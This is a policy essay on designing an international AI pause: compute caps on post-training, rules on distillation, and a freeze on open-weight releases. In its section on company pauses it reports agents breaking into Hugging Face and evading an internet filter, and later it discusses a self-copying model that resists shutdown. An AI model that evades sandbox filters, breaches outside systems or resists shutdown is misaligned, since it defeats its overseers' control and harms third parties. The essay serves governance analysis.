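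The techniques that Davidson and colleagues survey raise the same difficulty. A typical one uses no more than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the model. The cap equals 1% of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could apply such a technique to any model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for these techniques with a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a capability level below the one that now looks hazardous. The MIRI draft's low limit on pretraining provides some buffer for new models, but not for strong models that already exist.

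The cap would mainly constrain the companies doing the largest runs. A run that used ten times R1-Zero's GPU-hours on the same chips would exceed it even at the low end of Epoch's range. If the report about Composer 1.5 is right, that model's reinforcement learning would have exceeded the cap unless its base model took less than 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, which would make the base model small by 2026 standards.

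A cap on large runs would not stop small fine-tunes for misuse. Running at 35% of top speed, a server with eight H100s could fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens in about 19 hours, for roughly $310 at $2 per chip per hour. Removing a model's refusals usually takes much less data than that. A cap low enough to prevent such fine-tunes would also cover ordinary work by students, hobbyists and small companies.

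### Hard cases

**Successive runs.** The draft doesn't specify whether a developer must add runs together. The first reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3 Think took 95,900 GPU-hours, and the later extension took about 113,000. On Epoch's assumptions, each was below the cap, but together they used between 4 × 10²² and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which may have exceeded it. Ai2 described the later work as a continuation of the first run, but a developer facing a cap would have good reason to call it a new one. Inspectors could refuse a series of large runs because each would need their approval, but twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would also exceed the cap in total, and none of them would need approval.

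The obvious fix is to keep a running total of the training done on each model and everything derived from it. A company can do this for its own models, but it is harder for open-weight models, because thousands of people may hold copies and someone who downloads a fine-tuned version may not know how much training it has had.

In the reinforcement learning system that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, one part generates answers, two others help score them and a fourth updates the weights. Strictly speaking, only the fourth trains the model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6 more, so leaving out generation lowers the count by a quarter if the developer trains on every answer. The reduction is much larger if the developer discards most answers. For example, if the model generates sixteen answers of equal length and the developer trains it only on the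 best, generation accounts for 32 of every 38 operations. A cap that ignored generation would then permit more than six times as much computing as one that counted it.

Scher and colleagues' definition covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which seems to include generation during a reinforcement learning run. It's less clear whether it covers answers that a developer generates as ordinary inference and fine-tunes on months later. DeepSeek did something similar for R1 when it collected good answers from an earlier version and fine-tuned on them. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act count synthetic data generation towards training compute. A pause should do the same, no matter when the developer generated the text. If the text came from another company's stronger model, the fine-tuning run is also distillation.

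**Safety training and security patches.** Developers use the same methods to make a model safer as to make it more capable. Most safety work uses too little compute to be affected by the cap. Preference tuning for Olmo 3 Think, for example, used less than 1% of the compute the cap allows. Security patches below 10²² FLOP wouldn't need approval either, so a company could fix a newly discovered weakness without waiting for inspectors.

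Larger safety runs are harder to exempt because one run can serve several goals. The last round of reinforcement learning for R1 trained the model to be more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users prefer, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the mathematics examination rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The reasoning gain was small in this run, but a developer could put more reasoning training into the mix and still call the run safety training. If the MIRI draft's technical body exempts a large safety run, it should test the model's capabilities before and after.

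**Merged models.** Developers can combine several fine-tuned copies of a model by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. Simple averaging involves no learning or search, so it arguably isn't a training run under the draft. Five teams could each use nearly all of the cap to teach a copy a different skill, then average the results. The merged model might not keep every skill in full, but training its components would have used almost five times the permitted compute. A running total could address this if it counted the training compute of every merged copy.

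**Prompting and longer inference.** R1-Zero's score on the mathematics examination rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, with no change to its weights, when it answered each question repeatedly and its most common answer was counted. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold, although each answer took about ten times as much compute to generate. Scher and colleagues deliberately exclude prompting from their list of controlled training methods.

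Epoch AI argues that more inference is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference. But reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things that no amount of inference would achieve. A training cap would therefore slow the growth in what models can do at all, while users would keep finding better ways to run them. Stopping those gains too would require regulating the everyday use of AI, with much more surveillance.

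### How existing laws count modifications

European and Californian regulators have already had to decide when fine-tuning matters, although neither was designing a pause. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. They must then meet the AI Act's duties for the modification, such as documenting it. The rule assigns responsibility for a modified model but doesn't limit how much anyone may train it.

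One-third would be a very loose limit for a pause. It comes to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Olmo 3, 1.1 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2 × 10²⁴ for the larger DeepSeek-V4, or between 3.5 and 32 times the MIRI cap. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was far below the limit, at 3.75% of pretraining by GPU-hours. The limit also rises with the size of the original model. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is still substantially the same product, but a pause shouldn't give the developers of the largest models the most room for further training.

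California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This cumulative total handles successive runs better than the MIRI draft does.

A pause would work better if it added up compute as SB 53 does but started the count at zero on the day the pause began. Each existing model would then have a fixed compute allowance for all later training, including generating training text. If the pause instead kept SB 53's full count and only lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, even a tiny fine-tune of DeepSeek-V4 would be illegal, because the model is already over that limit.

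### When companies paused reinforcement learning

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning, though no law required it. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

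Anthropic chose a different scope. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks and software in which a model practises) for several weeks. It also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and announced its second pause, which was wider than the first and covered all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once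 it was confident in additional safeguards.

These episodes show that a large developer can stop reinforcement learning at short notice, and can do so selectively. The companies chose which runs to stop based on the purpose of the run, the riskiness of the environment and the strength of the model, and none used a FLOP threshold. They were most immediately worried about what agents might do during training and testing, when they have tools and possibly a route to the internet. Compute is a poor measure of that danger, because a small run with a badly secured connection could be riskier than a huge one on mathematics problems.

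The pauses are much weaker evidence that a lasting cap would work. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and the public knows about the pauses mainly from the companies' own statements. A company has good reasons to stop for a few weeks after a serious security failure, but it would have far less reason to stay below 10²³ FLOP for years while a competitor kept training.

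## Restricting distillation from stronger models

A developer who can't afford a large reinforcement learning run, or is legally barred from doing one, can train on the answers of a model whose owner has already paid for one. This training run can be small, so a pause enforced by measuring the size of training runs will have trouble detecting distillation.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

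The oldest method matches the teacher's output probabilities. A language model gives every token some probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks to reproduce all of a teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the single right answer. A common measure of the mismatch is:

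D = Σ p_teacher(x) × log(p_teacher(x) / p_student(x))

The sum runs over every possible next token x. Training reduces D, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. The method requires the teacher's weights or a service that returns the probability of every possible next token, but commercial services generally return few probabilities or none.

The second method is supervised fine-tuning on text generated by the teacher model, which anyone with an account can collect. The most valuable text from reasoning models is the step-by-step working before the answer, and several companies hide or summarise it partly for that reason.

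The teacher can also act as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning trains the student to score higher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude in this way to grade answers against a rubric. Because the student trains on its own text, a search of the training data for the teacher's writing would find nothing.

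### How much transfers

The DeepSeek-R1 preprint of January 2025 contains the best-known comparison between distillation and direct reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used two copies of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 samples produced with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
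|---|---|---|
| 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation performed much better, but the comparison leaves out the resources used to make R1. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

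A few weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data can be enough. They fine-tuned an instruction-following version of the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip per hour. The score on the mathematics examination rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they extended the model's reasoning. They had chosen the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, and training on the whole pool gave only a slightly better score on that examination. The most natural explanation is that the base model could already do much of the mathematics, and the examples taught it to reason at length.

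Access to the teacher's probabilities helps further. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning brought it to 67.6% on the same examination after 17,920 GPU-hours. Training it to match a larger Qwen model's probabilities on answers the student had written brought it to 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours.

Two studies suggest, though, that a follower needs a good base model of its own to gain much from distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from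 short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long reasoning.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about recent models in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September. It describes internal research in which distilling a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect. Anthropic also found that the teacher's safeguards don't transfer, which is plausible because a collection of answers about coding contains few refusals for the student to learn from.

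### Why a compute threshold misses it

Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass through R1's 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Three passes would take about 2.5 × 10²¹, which is 2.5% of the post-training cap in the MIRI draft and a quarter of the level at which developers would need approval. The s1 run took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming every chip ran at top speed throughout. The student's total excludes the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher, including about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain R1's base model.

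Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary pretraining in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They found that distillation works better when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, up to a level of compute that depends on the student's size. If a teacher must be trained for a single student, ordinary pretraining is generally the better use of compute. During a pause, followers would already have teachers, because a pause stops new frontier models but keeps existing ones in service.

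A rule on distillation has to measure something like how much teacher output the student used, rather than the teacher's training compute. If a regulator added the teacher's FLOP to the student's, a model trained on a single paragraph by DeepSeek-V3 would have 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP added to its total and exceed the MIRI draft's main limit. Counting only a share of the teacher's compute would avoid this, but nobody has a principled way to set the share, and companies often keep the training compute of closed models secret.

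### Permission and capability

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Users of an open-weight model can distil it on their own computers, with full access to its probabilities and no monitoring by a provider. Collecting answers from a paid service to build a competing model usually breaks the terms of use. American companies and officials object mainly to this last practice. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, typically through fraudulent accounts. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calls distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models.

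A pause can't simply adopt this distinction, because its rules have to depend on how strong the teacher is and how strong the student model becomes. Authorisation matters for commercial law, but a student model trained under licence is as capable as one trained on answers obtained by fraud. A company can also distil its own unreleased model into a public product without breaking anyone's terms, while someone who breaks the terms by using 500 answers for a thesis does not advance the frontier.

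### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs systematically. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

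In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic then alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Alibaba had no comment (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*).

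Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. Its count for Alibaba covers a period that overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two counts can't be added together.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning to fine-tune Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Collecting reasoning, partly from customers' requests passed on to Claude |
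| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning collected reasoning; grading outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying customers' sessions to make training data |

Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it said ran a reselling service through a shell company. It is hard to estimate the amount of training data from the number of exchanges. An exchange is one request and one response, and a single coding session can take hundreds. Some of the exchanges were ordinary customer questions, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of those it passed on.

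The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

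The companies have said little in reply. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six immediately answered a request for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called it a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

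Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's description of its own records. The company says it identified who was responsible through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic hasn't published the logs. It also has a commercial interest, because distillation lets competitors undercut its prices as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use.

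### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's newest generally available model, to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. Moonshot had not responded when *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the claim.

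Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation. Several researchers pointed this out to the South China Morning Post, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The timing casts some doubt on the government's claim. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its report on the model's testing, on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared, and US export controls interrupted access to Fable until the end of June. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can take days or less, so Moonshot could have used Fable late in development. But Fable is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's ability. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was evaluating K3 internally in April or May, though nobody has confirmed this.

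Other evidence comes from K3's own answers. The Russian news site The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had analysed them and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share. K3 therefore probably trained on text in which an assistant called itself Claude. The answers don't show how Moonshot got that text, which could have come from the open web, from a reseller or from Moonshot's own accounts.

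Anthropic's September report supports a narrower accusation than the one Kratsios made. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that it extracted reasoning from saved exchanges for training. The vast majority of the requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained on Claude's output, but the claim that Fable was important to K3 remains unproven.

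### What service providers can detect

Providers see requests, accounts and payments, and large campaigns leave patterns in all three. Help Net Security lists the advisory's warning signs, including accounts with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. The content of requests can also reveal a campaign. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, look suspicious even though a single such request would not. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

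But providers can't see what a customer does with the answers. A thousand requests, enough for an experiment like s1, wouldn't stand out from a day's ordinary use. Requests that a company passes on from its own customers look normal because real people wrote them. A developer who buys old transcripts never contacts the provider, and nobody can monitor distillation from downloaded weights.

Banning accounts has limited effect because distillation is only part of a larger trade. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) describes a grey market that sells American AI services to students, programmers, hobbyists and companies in China, sometimes at 70–90% below official prices. Sellers create fake identities, and when those fail, they recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some also sell their customers' conversation logs to model developers.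 Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Providers can also make their answers less useful for training a student model. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the advisory recommends varying the responses to suspected distillers or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without being told. These defences have some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable's cyber capabilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its employees judged their safeguards weaker. One provider's defences may therefore just shift distillation to other models, which is a reason for a common rule.

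### The American response

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren dismissed these measures as weak. That same month, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In June the administration considered adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List remained possible for companies that stole intellectual property.

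Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim prepared an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies that improperly used American model output to train competing models. Eastland reported that a related House bill also had sponsors from both parties. Lawmakers were still considering penalties in September, and that month's advisory only recommends precautions to AI companies.

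All these measures aim to protect American companies from foreign copying. None would restrict an American company from distilling its own models or selling another company permission to distill them, so a pause that relied on these measures would still allow both.

### Catching up with a paused frontier

Some people fear that distillation would let trailing developers catch up to a paused frontier and then pass it. This could happen only if the paused models or their transcripts remain available, the trailing developers have good base models and are free to keep training, and distillation transfers the capabilities that matter.

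The same accusations also support the opposite argument. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, a pause by the leaders would leave followers without better models to distill from, and their progress would slow soon after they caught up. This argument holds only if followers can't advance much by themselves and the leaders stop improving their models. Under a pretraining-only pause, the leaders' models would keep improving, and followers could keep distilling from them.

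Both arguments can be right about different periods, and a simple model shows what they disagree on. Suppose a follower's progress has two parts:

speed = r + k × gap

Here r is the speed the follower could manage alone, k measures how quickly it can close the gap by distillation, and the gap is its distance behind the leaders. Let v be the leaders' speed before the pause, with the follower a steady number of months behind. When the leaders stop completely, the follower catches up after

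lag × ln(v/r) / (1 − r/v)

months. If a perfect ban on distillation began on the same day, it would take lag × v/r months instead. The table assumes a lag of six months, within the range of four to seven that NDTV attributes to the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Follower's own speed, as a share of the leaders' | Months to catch up with distillation | Months without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 60 |
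| 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 7 | 7.5 |

In every case, the follower continues at its own speed after catching up. A ban gains nearly four years against a follower that depends almost entirely on distillation, and only a few weeks against one that doesn't. The model is crude. It puts all capabilities on one scale, and it counts everything followers learn from leaders as distillation, including what they read in published research, so the true benefit of a ban would be smaller.

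Nobody has measured r. R1-Zero improved greatly through reinforcement learning without a teacher, though its base model had seen some AI-written answers on the web. Kratsios's allegation about GB300 chips also suggests that Moonshot does a lot of its own training. But companies probably wouldn't conduct 151 million exchanges if they gained little from them. A middle value seems more likely than either extreme, in which case a ban would delay followers by months. Officials who call distillation the core of Chinese AI development imply that r is low. They should therefore accept that an American pause would give away less than its opponents usually claim, at least once followers have caught up.

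### What a workable clause might say

A clause for an agreement like the MIRI draft could run as follows:

1. A developer must get approval before training a general-purpose model on more than 100 million tokens of output from listed models.
2. Output includes answers, reasoning, token probabilities and training tasks. If a listed model grades other text, the graded text counts in full.
3. The technical body lists models by measured capability. The rule also binds the company that owns a listed model.
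4. The total includes listed-model output that reached the student through earlier versions or through an intermediate model.
5. Text from the public web doesn't count, unless the developer knew or should have known that the source was a collection of model output.
6. Developers must record where their generated training data came from.

The limit is a judgement. It equals about 2% of the data in R1's fine-tuning set.

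**Synthetic data.** Developers generate a great deal of training text with their own models, and the clause allows this if the generating model isn't listed. A company would need approval to have a listed model write 50 billion tokens of exercises for a cheaper one. The technical body could grant it if tests showed that the cheaper model stayed below the level for listing. The same rule would apply to transcripts a developer buys. But the clause wouldn't cover Alibaba's alleged use of Claude to help build its training software, because that code never becomes training data. Stopping that kind of help would require a rule on how people use existing models.

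**Academic use.** An experiment like s1 would need no approval, since even at R1's average length its 1,000 examples would total about 5 million tokens. Repeating DeepSeek's distillation of R1, at 4.3 billion tokens, would need approval if R1 were listed. The exemption would still allow some effective distillation, since s1's small dataset nearly doubled a model's score on a hard examination. A limit low enough to prevent this would require approval for many student projects, and inspectors would have little chance of finding runs that violated it.

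**AI text on the open web.** If only 1% of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 came from listed models, that would be 55 billion tokens, 550 times the limit. No developer can reliably identify such text, so without the fifth provision almost any new pretraining run might break the rule. The exception for known collections is meant to stop a company from posting a billion tokens of Claude's reasoning on a public site and then claiming to have found them there. It would be harder to apply to a forum where people paste chatbot answers among their own. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's records. If a model called itself Claude, they would have reason to ask for those records, but this wouldn't prove a violation.

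## Halting new open-weight releases

Limits on distillation work only while the teacher model's owner controls access to the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. A ban on new open-weight releases would apply before that control is lost.

### What a release rule adds to a training ban

A ban on large training runs would still leave developers with new models to publish, including models they finished before the pause but kept private. Most of the world's strongest models are in this group. Meta, for example, plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press. The previous version, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. The MIRI draft has no rule against releasing the weights of version 1.2.

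Other new releases would come from training runs small enough to be lawful. The MIRI draft allows approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what Olmo 3 used. A model trained with that much compute is weak by 2026 standards, but training methods are becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from threefold, the figure behind the MIRI draft, to sixtyfold. Even at the lowest rate, after two years a run at this limit would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, close to the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4's larger model. If the draft's limits on research failed to prevent this, a release rule could still keep the resulting models from spreading.

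### What counts as a release

For the purposes of a pause, a model is released when its developer loses control over who holds the weights. Posting the weights on Hugging Face is a release. So is offering them to anyone who fills in a form and accepts a licence, because a licence does little to control what people do afterwards. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were put to military use in China, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. Selling answers through an API isn't a release, since the weights stay on machines the developer controls.

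Sharing with selected partners is harder to classify. A closed developer may need to place its weights in a cloud company's data centre to serve customers, and a ban on every transfer would stop that for little benefit. But a developer could also send the weights to 500 "partners", and one careless recipient could make them public. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, though verifying that nobody had made more copies would be extremely difficult. A rule could permit transfers to named recipients who meet the developer's own security standard and are barred from passing the weights on. It could treat any other transfer as a release.

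Fine-tunes of old open models are by far the most common kind of new open-weight release. Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A literal ban on new weights would cover every further fine-tune, however trivial. According to the National Law Review, a US export rule of January 2025 counted a further-trained open model as new only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. That threshold is far too loose for a pause, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations is 250 times the MIRI draft's cap on post-training. A better threshold would be 10²² FLOP of total training since the pause began, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. Smaller fine-tunes could stay exempt unless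 they made the model markedly better at something dangerous.

Developers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Kimi K3 fits on 18 GPUs at half a byte per weight but would need 70 at two bytes. Because the compressed copy behaves much like the original, the simplest rule is to treat them as one model. People could then post a compressed copy only if the original was already public. A smaller model made by distillation is a new model, and its release needs a separate decision.

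A ban on publishing weights can't prevent theft or leaks, because these happen without the developer deciding to publish. But governments can require good security and make it illegal to repost stolen weights. They should also specify that a leaked model doesn't legally count as an open one. Otherwise, a developer could arrange a leak and then publish the model officially.

### Why nobody can undo a release

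Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, co-wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. In *The Closing Window* he asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decide to. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help someone build a model that could, or if people could modify it to do either.

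He first argues that training is easier to control than inference because it needs far more hardware. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and there are few enough data centres of that size for governments to find and monitor. The finished model can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs, so if someone publishes the weights, a government has to control inference on every cluster that could run the model.

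The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. At half a byte per weight, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would take 0.8 terabytes and fit, while Kimi K3 would be slightly too big. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

Recalling the weights wouldn't work either, because nobody can verify that they are gone. Ordinary training already spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The largest open models are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove that no copies remain, since an attacker might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer could do so more easily than an outsider. A government that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not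 prove it to a rival. This problem exists as soon as a model is trained, but publication makes it much worse by adding thousands of unknown holders.

Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research. Anyone holding such a model could use inference alone to look for training methods that need less compute. As those methods improved, governments would have to lower the compute threshold and monitor smaller clusters until the approach stopped working, for example because someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer GPU. Restrictions on research wouldn't help much, because they are designed for the small number of people who can currently advance the frontier.

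Barnett rates the release of such a model as "almost impossible" to reverse, and the problem of untracked chips as only difficult. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even worse. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND that considered shutting down the global internet in response, but doubts even this would be enough.

Hardly anyone disputes that released weights can be copied. Even the July 2026 industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them. It is less certain that a release would end governments' ability to restrain AI, because the chips needed to run those weights eventually fail. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. If they did, the unmonitored stock would shrink as old chips failed. That would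 take many years, though, and a model that speeds up research could do its damage much sooner.

### From one dangerous model to every release

Barnett's argument is about a model that doesn't exist yet. He writes that today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous, and he would let people keep running them. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, tracking what models can do, and pursuing diplomacy, but he does not recommend a ban on open-weight releases. Extending his argument to a halt on all new releases requires the further premise that nobody can reliably tell which release would be the dangerous one.

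He provides some support for that premise. He sees no clear "points of no return", thinks benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and advises governments to act early. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

But unlike the decision to train a model, the decision to release one comes after the model exists, so evaluators can test its abilities for as long as they like instead of having to predict them. A pause should make this easier, because developers will face less commercial pressure to hurry if no new frontier models are on the way.

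Some arithmetic helps to show what a freeze would gain over testing. Suppose a fraction p of new releases would be catastrophically dangerous, and tests miss a fraction m of those. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through in n releases is:

1 − (1 − p × m)ⁿ

If p were one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, a hundred releases without tests (m = 1) would have a 9.5% chance of including a dangerous model. With tests that missed one dangerous model in ten, the chance would be about 1%. A freeze would remove that remaining 1%, but it would also block a hundred releases that are almost certainly all harmless. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who expects it to be human extinction could reasonably decide that a freeze is justified.

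The calculation overstates how reliable testing is, because it assumes that the tests' mistakes are independent. Evaluators who overlook one route to harm will overlook it in every model. They also test a model in its current form, while users will have years to improve it with further training and better tools. Evaluators would need to fine-tune the model themselves and leave a generous margin for later improvements.

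The case for freezing weak models fails even on pessimistic assumptions, because a new model gives a malicious user almost nothing if stronger weights are already public. For this reason, the January 2025 export rule exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. A pause could include a similar exemption but base the limit on capability, since compute is a poor guide to capability once methods improve. The limit would have to be fixed on the day the pause began. If it rose with each new release, as it did under the export rule, one company's decision to publish a stronger model would allow everyone else to match it.

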